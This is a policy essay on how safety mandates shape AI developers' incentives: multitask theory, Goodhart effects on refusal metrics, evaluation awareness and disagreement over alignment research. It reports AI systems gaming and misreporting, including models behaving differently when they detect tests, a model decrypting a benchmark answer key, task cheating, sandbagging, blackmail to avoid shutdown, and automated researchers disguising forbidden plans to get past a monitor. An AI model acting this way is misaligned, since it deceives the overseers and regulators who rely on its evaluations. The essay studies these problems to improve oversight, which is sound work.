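Evaluations and alignment research need some of the same people and chips. A researcher who can design a good test for deception could probably also study what causes it, and a chip running evaluations can't run an experiment at the same time. Deadlines make the conflict worse, because SB 53 requires a transparency report when a new frontier model comes out, whereas a research project can usually wait another month. Outside reviews, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, also take staff time.

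However, evaluations and research also share tools and findings. Anthropic investigated whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recognize tests without saying so, and the answer mattered to readers of the system card and to researchers studying how models conceal what they know. A company's researchers can also reuse software it built to monitor a model's reasoning during an evaluation.

These shared benefits encourage a developer to do more research only if they lower its research costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus depends on how tasks interact in the agent's costs, and that interactions in the principal's benefits have no similar effect. Evaluations and alignment research may well be worth more together, since it helps to have both a safer model and a way to check it, but that alone gives a developer no reason to do more research when a regulator requires more evaluations.

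Rewarding compliance work can reduce research even when a developer can hire more staff. The usual complaint assumes a fixed staff, so that every hour spent on a report is taken from research. In the illustration, total effort grows from 3.33 to 4.67 when the reward rises from 0 to 2 with $\gamma = 0.5$, but research still halves because expanding one activity makes the other harder. Hiring solves the problem only if it weakens that link. A large developer could probably hire separate people to run standard tests and write reports, and buy them their own computing time, which would bring $\gamma$ close to zero for that work. It would have more trouble hiring experienced researchers who can tell whether a test measures anything, especially if every other developer was also trying to hire them.

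Nobody appears to have measured $\gamma$ at an AI company. It is probably positive in the weeks before a release, when staff and computing power are fixed, and for tests that a developer repeats on every model without learning much. It could be negative over a year or more, particularly for new evaluations that reveal unexpected behaviour.

### Tests of the theory in factories and schools

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest support for the theory. It reports a field experiment in five Chinese firms that made products such as clocks and alarm devices. Managers could count what each worker produced, but their light inspections did not identify who had made a faulty item. The researchers offered workers quantity bonuses worth about 40% of base pay, and secretly hired inspectors to check each item and record who had made it.

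The bonus raised output per hour by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%, but the size of the effect depended on how the firms normally paid their workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, productivity rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers whose ordinary pay already depended on output, productivity rose by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The published version, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers. A regulator who can count a developer's evaluations but can't judge its research is in much the same position as the firms' managers. If the comparison holds, a mandate would most distort the work of developers that previously had little reason to run evaluations.

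Other studies have found weaker effects or none. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed and note that in most of it the employer could see the unrewarded work. Two of the same researchers had previously offered a quantity bonus in one of these factories for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. In another experiment, an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. Some null results are weak evidence either way. For example, a study of performance pay in American health plans found no noticeable effect on unrewarded care, but it found none on rewarded care either.

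Evidence from schools is the most awkward for the theory, because teaching was its original example. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes a randomized trial of teacher bonuses in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. After two years, students in schools that offered bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than students in other schools, and the paper reports no evidence of adverse consequences. Marginal Revolution's *Shout it from the Rooftops! Performance Pay for Teachers in India* (2013) reports that students also did better in subjects that earned no bonus. For students who spent all five years of primary school in the programme, the gains in mathematics and language were 0.54 and 0.35 standard deviations.

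The subjects seem to have been complements in these schools, perhaps because a child who reads better can learn more from a science lesson. But tests still measured the improvement in the unrewarded subjects. Opponents of performance pay were worried about curiosity and creative thinking, so the trial addresses only part of their objection.

Across these studies, rewarded work tends to displace other work when nobody can see who neglected it. Alignment research is partly visible because outside researchers can read and criticize what a developer publishes, and the developer's managers presumably have some idea of whether a project is going well. A mandate is therefore more likely to displace research that the developer keeps internal, because outsiders won't notice if it stops.

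### How much research developers do voluntarily

A mandate can displace only research that a developer would otherwise have done. In the illustration, if the tasks compete and the firm gains nothing from research ($b_2 = 0$), it does no research with or without the mandate. Raising the reward from 0 to 2 then increases its evaluations from 2 to 4 and the gross benefit from 4 to 8. The multitask problem is therefore most serious for developers that already do a lot of alignment research, and a rule that improves careless developers could make these conscientious ones worse.

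Developers have some selfish reasons to do this research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) considers how reputation, regulation and usefulness affect what they choose to study. Customers will want AI agents that cooperate well with one another, so developers benefit from research on cooperation. But if several companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, which weakens the reputational reason to prevent it. $b_2$ therefore varies by research topic, and a mandate could displace some topics but not others.

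These private reasons are probably too weak. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers underinvest in safety, citing OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, so they may see the worst shortage in research on rarer and graver risks. The survey measured opinions, not spending. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, before California passed SB 53, so compliance with that law can't have been the cause, and voluntary research can evidently shrink without a mandate.

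Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is closer to a test, because it publicly committed the company to particular safeguards. The policy prompted a concentrated effort to protect model weights, and the employee who led its 2026 rewrite worries that this may have caused the company to underinvest in more ordinary security measures. He also believes that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with certain weapons, and that some of the skills the company built in the process will be useful more broadly. His account suggests that rewarded safety work can both compete with other safety work and complement it. But it is only weak evidence about how the law affects alignment research, because it is the recollection of one person who wanted the policy changed, and it describes a voluntary policy's effect on security.

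Anthropic's rewritten policy shows how a research goal can become something easier to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the policy's new roadmap of non-binding safety goals, one of which was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved this goal, since the projects had started, and replaced it with more detailed ones. Anyone with access to the company can confirm that a project has started, but that is almost no evidence that the research is any good. If a law penalized missed goals, developers would have a strong reason to choose goals like this one. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could instead commit to minimum staffing or investment, although spending is also only a rough guide to the quality of research.

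### Separating evaluations from research

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An employer can then offer strong incentives for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. A developer could similarly give its evaluation team a separate budget and its own computing power, so that a release deadline didn't interrupt research. Anthropic already has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework among the documents that address its legal duties, though this doesn't necessarily mean it has separate staff for that work.

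Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. At an AI company, the effect of separating the two tasks would also depend on $\gamma$. Separation would protect research if the tasks compete, but if they help each other, it would cut researchers off from evaluation tools and findings that help their work. A developer might do better to separate routine testing from research but keep its researchers involved in designing new evaluations.

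In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can't reward a task directly can still encourage it by weakening the rewards for tasks that compete with it. A regulator can't organize a developer's staff, but it could demand less measured work by dropping required evaluations whose results would not affect any decision about an AI model.

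## What happens to safety metrics when they become compliance targets

Even a well-chosen evaluation can lose its value once a penalty depends on the result. A developer that needs a higher score can make its model safer, or it can find an easier way to raise the score. This differs from the multitask problem, where the measured work is real but crowds out other work, because here even the measured work may not improve safety.

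In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data is likely to collapse when officials start using it "for control purposes". This is the original form of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can cause the collapse.

### Four ways a refusal rate can stop measuring safety

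One safety metric is the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests on a fixed list that a model declines to answer. A regulator who requires a high refusal rate uses it as a proxy for the goal, a model that does little harm.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measurement. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model and submits the one with the best refusal rate, it will partly be picking the luckiest version. Suppose the true refusal rates and the test's random errors are both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma^2$. A version that scores $d$ points above the average is then better, on average, by only

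$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With equal variances, a 6-point lead shrinks to 3. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric, though a regulator can correct for it by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score moves outside the range in which anyone has studied it. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more of the listed requests may well be better at recognizing harm. But models that refuse 99.9% of them may also refuse any sentence containing the word "poison", including a parent's question about what a child has just swallowed.

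In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and safety. Suppose developers with high refusal rates have few misuse incidents because they also monitor their users for abuse. A regulator who notices the pattern might order every developer to install a filter that blocks the listed requests. Refusal rates would rise everywhere, but the other developers still wouldn't monitor their users, so incidents would fall much less than the regulator expected.

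Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the metric. A developer facing a fine can train its model to refuse every listed request while leaving it as willing as before to answer anything else. This variant matters most for a mandate because the penalty itself gives developers a reason to game the metric.

The damage from making a safety metric a target depends on how badly the metric can be wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the metric misses the true goal by a very large amount. If a refusal test is never wrong by more than a few points, chasing it mostly wastes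 money. But if a few very dangerous models can get excellent scores, a regulator who selects for high scores may approve one of them.

### What a point costs

Suppose a rule requires a score of 90 on a safety test and a developer's model scores 70. Raising the score by making the model safer costs $2 million a point, and raising it by tuning the model to the test costs $200,000 a point. The developer can spend $40 million on a safer model or $4 million on one that is no safer than before, and the regulator sees a 90 either way.

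Some developers would still do the real work, because safety has value to them. Let $v$ be what a point of real improvement is worth to the developer, in millions of dollars, perhaps through fewer lawsuits. Without any rule, it improves the model if $v > 2$. Under the rule, real improvement has a net cost of $2 - v$ a point, so the developer prefers it to tuning only if

$$2 - v < 0.2, \quad \text{or} \quad v > 1.8$$

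The rule therefore makes models safer only at developers whose $v$ is between 1.8 and 2, and these developers were already close to doing the work. If the regulator could raise the cost of tuning to $1.5 million a point, the range would widen to between 0.5 and 2.

Large fines could also deter tuning. Tuning saves this developer $36 million, so the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed that amount. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small even if the state caught every case. A fine of $1.4 billion, roughly the European maximum for a company with Anthropic's revenue, would be enough if the chance of detection exceeded about 2.6%. Both calculations assume that tuning breaks the law, which a prosecutor might struggle to establish. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody has drawn a clear line between training that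 resembles a test and training aimed at it.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Sometimes a developer doesn't have to tune for the score, because it rises whenever the developer's models become more capable. The essay *Beware safety-washing* uses "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety a high priority. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, narrowed the term to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, which researchers could measure.

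They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

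| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Even-handed decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −67% |
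| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. A developer could meet a TruthfulQA target by waiting for its next, larger model. A WMDP target would be harder to meet this way, because larger models tend to contain more information that is useful for weapons.

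An improvement can still be real when the correlation is high. A model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit. But the score is weak evidence that the developer made any special effort on safety, which is what a mandate is supposed to secure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and may not hold for current ones.

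Instructions for using a benchmark properly don't seem to help much. The bias test BBQ includes a set of questions meant only as a comparison, and scores on that set had a 77% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported those scores as a safety result anyway. A better-designed metric can help more. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues removed the part of the formula that rewards accuracy, the correlation fell to 20%.

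Later work found problems that these correlations could not reveal. Stanovsky and colleagues put 160 dangerous requests to 11 models in 20 wordings each, and used another model to judge the 35,200 replies. Some changes were as small as switching between upper and lower case. Safety scores varied between wordings by at least 5% for most models and by as much as 20% for one, Mixtral 8x7B, so a developer could raise a model's score by choosing the wording. Other researchers have asked whether models behave the same way when they detect a test. This matters most for benchmarks of behaviour such as Sycophancy.

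### When models recognize a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognize an evaluation. It asked twelve models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The main measure is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each beat their predecessors.

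This experiment measures what models can do when asked directly, but they may not consider whether they are being tested unless someone asks. Researchers therefore also count how often models raise the possibility unprompted. Hobbhahn (2025) gives figures for this in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, drawing on his work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The rate was 20.6% for experimental models after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, compared with 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These rates depend heavily on the test, since Apollo also found that Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some experiments.

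Training can unintentionally increase a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and others that found a large rise after training to improve capabilities. Li and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

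A falling rate is harder to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. As with Claude Opus 4.6, the model may have noticed as many tests but mentioned them less. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six other models. Every model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but at least 93.9% of the replies showed no sign of awareness.

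Even the measured rate of written signs of awareness depends on who grades the replies and how. Heidari and colleagues had another AI model grade each reply for awareness, first from 0 to 3 and then from 0 to 100. For the fine-tuned versions of the Olmo 3 models, about 3–6% of replies scored above zero on the first scale and 57–67% on the second. If a law capped the share of replies scoring above zero at 10%, these models would comply on the first scale but not on the second.

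Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers inserted it. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and another that found little effect in other models. OpenAI describes how awareness could also make a model look less safe, because the model may recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that testers will reward it for following every instruction. A regulator therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

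### How to score a model that cheats

Models sometimes use their knowledge of a test to cheat on it. Heidari and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at 1,266 problems from BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web. In two cases, after ordinary searching had failed, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried this another 16 times. More reasoning may make such behaviour slightly more common, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak positive relationship between how much a model reasons and how often it exploits flaws in a task.

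Two cases of cheating in 1,266 barely change a score, but frequent cheating can change it greatly. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. As a result, its June 2026 estimate of Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Transformer notes that the lower figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

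Suppose a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but not under the alternative, which counts it as success. The standard method would also give developers who want to stay below 24 hours a reason not to reduce cheating, because a model that cheats more fails more tasks and so appears less capable. Counting cheating as success would remove that incentive, but it would credit models with abilities they may not have.

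### Volkswagen's emissions test

Volkswagen showed that a company can defeat a test even when the measurement is accurate. American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, and measured emissions in a laboratory. The rule was outcome-based, since Volkswagen could meet the limit however it liked. Between 2008 and 2015 it sold diesel cars with software that recognized the laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about half a million in the United States.

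Outsiders discovered the problem by testing diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. Engineers at West Virginia University ran the tests with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. John German, who helped lead the work, had expected the cars to be fairly clean and hoped to use the results to improve diesel cars in Europe. Instead, one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. After further investigation, the Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company in September 2015.

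Regulators could copy this approach by comparing how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves for real users. The engineers in West Virginia could measure emissions without Volkswagen's help, but regulators would have more trouble because the AI developer holds the records of real conversations.

Blame would also be harder to establish. Volkswagen's software was evidence of intent, because someone had to write it. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company planning it, and an investigator couldn't find the difference by reading its weights. A law that punished only deliberate deception would not cover this case.

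### Making tests harder to game

Regulators can't stop developers from wanting a high score, but they can make it harder to tune for one. Each way of doing so has drawbacks.

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them directly. But if an evaluator sends the questions to a model running on the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so the test may stop being secret after one use. The test's design needs to be kept secret too. In a 2026 study that Heidari and colleagues cite, models scored as safer after being trained on documents describing how evaluations work, without ever mentioning that they were being tested. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, and a developer facing a fine could reasonably ask to see the questions its model failed.

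Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks but makes scores harder to compare. The wording effects that Stanovsky and colleagues measured are large enough to turn an unchanged model's pass at 90 into a fail in the next round. A regulator could average over many wordings, as they did, but with 20 wordings each, 160 questions become 3,200. Someone also has to write new questions of similar difficulty for each round.

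Testing at random times stops a developer from preparing a special version for a known date. A regulator could test a released model without warning by using ordinary customer accounts. Before release, the developer has to provide access, so it knows that a test is coming. Random timing also doesn't hide the questions, and a model may still recognize them.

More realistic questions would help keep models from recognizing tests, but they are hard to produce. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last replies and has the model under test write new ones. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the results, even when they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models. These may not exist for a model that isn't public yet, and if the model is public, a regulator would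 have to ask the developer for its users' private conversations.

Several metrics are harder to game than one, though Manheim and Garrabrant expect similar dynamics when there are several. In the illustration, if a developer had to tune separately for each test at $0.2 million a point, the regulator would need ten tests before tuning cost as much as real improvement. It would need more if tuning for one test also raised scores on others. Ten benchmarks that all track capability would add little protection, because a larger model would score higher on all of them.

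Regulators could also run the tests themselves. The developer could then no longer choose the wording, the scoring rule or which results to report. The regulator would have to make those choices, preferably before seeing any results, because METR's experience with Sol shows how much can depend on them. It would also have to pay for the work. And a developer that passed a flawed official test could cite the result in its defence if the model later caused harm.

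Testers with access to a model's internal workings may be able to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves. A regulator examining a frontier model would not know what to look for, and would need much deeper access than developers usually give outsiders.

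### What a score can still rule out

Metrics are more useful for showing that a model can't do something dangerous. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating beyond human control. A model that fails half of all tasks lasting about three hours is unlikely to complete a research project that takes people months, even if METR had underestimated the time horizon by half. The exact number matters less when the margin is this wide. With Sol, the margin had largely gone, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

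On a test for dangerous capabilities, unlike most tests, the developer wants a low score. The developer can get one by testing carelessly, and a model can produce one by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator should therefore trust a low score only if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform its best, for example by giving it good tools and removing its tendency to refuse.

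Bad results on ordinary safety tests are more credible than good ones, because the developer had a strong incentive to avoid them. In the illustration, the original score of 70 is more believable than the later 90. A regulator could use a failing score to delay a release without treating a passing score as proof of safety.

Regulators can also keep a measure useful by attaching no penalty to it. OpenAI followed the same principle when it chose not to train against Sol's chain of thought. If a law fined developers for every sign of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, developers would have a reason to train those signs away, and the misbehaviour could continue unseen.

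## Disagreement among researchers over what counts as good alignment work

If a regulator hired the best alignment researchers and gave them all of a developer's records, they could tell whether the developer's experiments were honest and competent. But they would probably disagree about which experiments make advanced AI safer, because alignment researchers disagree about what the main problem is. A regulator that penalized poor alignment work would therefore often have to take a side in a scientific dispute.

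### Four views of the problem

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks that testing and training today's models brings steady progress. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, relies mainly on automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot over six months of 2025. Leike also reports that a simple fix, adding some training data aimed at "agentic misalignment" (such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down), reduced the rate of this behaviour to essentially zero. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Someone with this view would credit any measured reduction in misbehaviour and give little credit to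 theory that is never applied to a real model. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

Other researchers want to understand a model's internals before they trust its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability research uses a neural network's internal activity to explain what it is computing, and Amodei hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems in models. He has also warned, as Transformer reports, that AI systems more powerful than people would have many more ways to hide their actions or deceive us. On a strict version of this view, a good score on a behavioural test gives little assurance unless researchers can explain what inside the model produced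 it. Amodei presumably doesn't hold the strict version, since Anthropic runs many behavioural tests.

A third group accepts the progress but doubts that it will carry over to systems more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but Transformer reports that he sees overseeing systems smarter than humans as the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to start breaking down when systems reach that level. Leike agrees that the problem is unsolved. He says that if researchers could not read and understand what models produce, as they can now, training would feel like chasing a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. People in this group would credit work on scalable oversight (ways for people or weaker models to supervise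 stronger ones) and give much less weight to another improvement in today's chatbots.

Leike disagrees with some of them about what to do next. He argues that people need only build an AI researcher about as good as they are, check its work, and let it figure out how to align a superhuman system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, reply that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, where success is a matter of judgement, and that people can't reliably supervise many of them. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing safety argument with a serious mistake in it, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. A commenter on Leike's essay adds that human science catches errors partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model may all make the same one.

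The most sceptical view is that alignment can't be solved once and for all, and wouldn't be enough if it were. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives three reasons:

- People's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so there is no fixed target to align a model to.
- Even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet it in every situation. One proof that Großmann cites shows that a finite number of observations generally can't establish this when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.
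- Systems that are each well aligned can still do harm together. For example, pricing agents that all serve their owners faithfully might push up prices for everyone.

Großmann concedes that the mathematical results describe worst cases and that developers can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions. In Großmann's view, alignment work deserves credit as one form of risk control, alongside political and institutional measures, but a certificate declaring a model "aligned" would be only for show. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the danger is grave and wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. Großmann criticizes this position too, because it assumes that the problem has a final solution.

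### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher and asked it to fix ten faults in smaller models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and inventing facts. The study is a useful test case because it reports its methods and results in detail.

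For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor then read the code and rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used test data. Approved methods got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers shared their scores on a leaderboard.

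Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 60 to 80 on a test scored out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

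Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually reduced the fault in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. In a further test, optimizing for only one benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized, which is relevant to any regulator considering a single mandatory test.

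The comparison between automated and human researchers is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. Both figures are averages, but the automated researchers could keep improving their methods during their runs, while the six people behind the 20% figure couldn't revise theirs. Anthropic also says Claude's best method on deception performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

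Picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also inflates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average.

They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

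### Four grades for the same experiment

Leike would probably rate this work highly. He had argued that researchers could automate the parts of alignment where they can measure progress, and the study did so for about $4 an hour per automated researcher, compared with the $150 an hour it paid people. The study then used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. However, the automated researcher had optimized for that same audit, so this result is less protected against overfitting than those of the main experiment.

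A researcher who prioritizes understanding a model's internals would ask what the training had changed inside the model. A model that stops lying in tests may have become more honest or may have learned when lying gets penalized, and the benchmarks can't fully separate the two. Some of the winning methods adjusted internal activity. On sycophancy, for instance, Claude steered the model's internal representations to produce cleaner training examples. But Chen and colleagues still judged success by the models' behavior.

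Bowkis and colleagues might accept every number in the study by Chen and colleagues and still say that it doesn't address their main worry. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks partly because of that worry, and they say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They seem to have been unsure how much to claim. The version of their paper with the broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The version with the narrower title refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is better wording because people chose those benchmarks.

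Großmann would see the study as a good example of a narrow objective achieved under restricted conditions. It covers ten faults, and Chen and colleagues note that fixing one can make another worse. They didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

These grades are inferred from what each person has written, and they might give higher or lower grades themselves. But none of the differences depends on an undisclosed fact that a regulator could demand from Anthropic. A regulator judging whether this research met a legal duty to do "adequate" alignment work would have to decide how much progress on current models matters for future ones.

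### How far the company ratings agree

Published ratings give a rough idea of how much graders differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as outside testing, whistleblower protection and safety research. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. SaferAI rates only a company's risk management. Its scores for twelve safety frameworks showed how little developers had promised. The table below ranks the five companies both organisations have covered.

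| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Safety Index, July 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In July 2025, the index and SaferAI's ratings put eight of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order. The two pairs they disagreed on both included Meta. A year later, the index had moved Meta above xAI, as SaferAI had ranked them.

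Graders agree more than the disputes over alignment would suggest, but their ratings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers do the scoring. The graders also mostly see the same public documents, and the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what companies claim. Two graders may agree that Anthropic publishes more than xAI without knowing which company's research is better.

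The index's reviewers disagreed with prevailing views about the research itself. One called interpretability inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another made the same criticism of alignment, saying it was arguably working "too well" in cases of psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots, because the models went along with what users wanted. Chen and colleagues, however, count such sycophancy as an alignment failure. Graders could therefore treat the same behaviour as evidence of too little alignment or too much, depending on how they define alignment.

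The institute averages the seven reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed. Some companies also reject the criteria. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company with a failing grade has a motive to say this, but a court hearing an appeal against a penalty would have to consider the objection.

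### Two committees, the same papers

Machine learning has better evidence on how well experts agree about research. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or about 26%. Since each committee accepted around 22.5% of papers, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. The reviewers did better than chance, but each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

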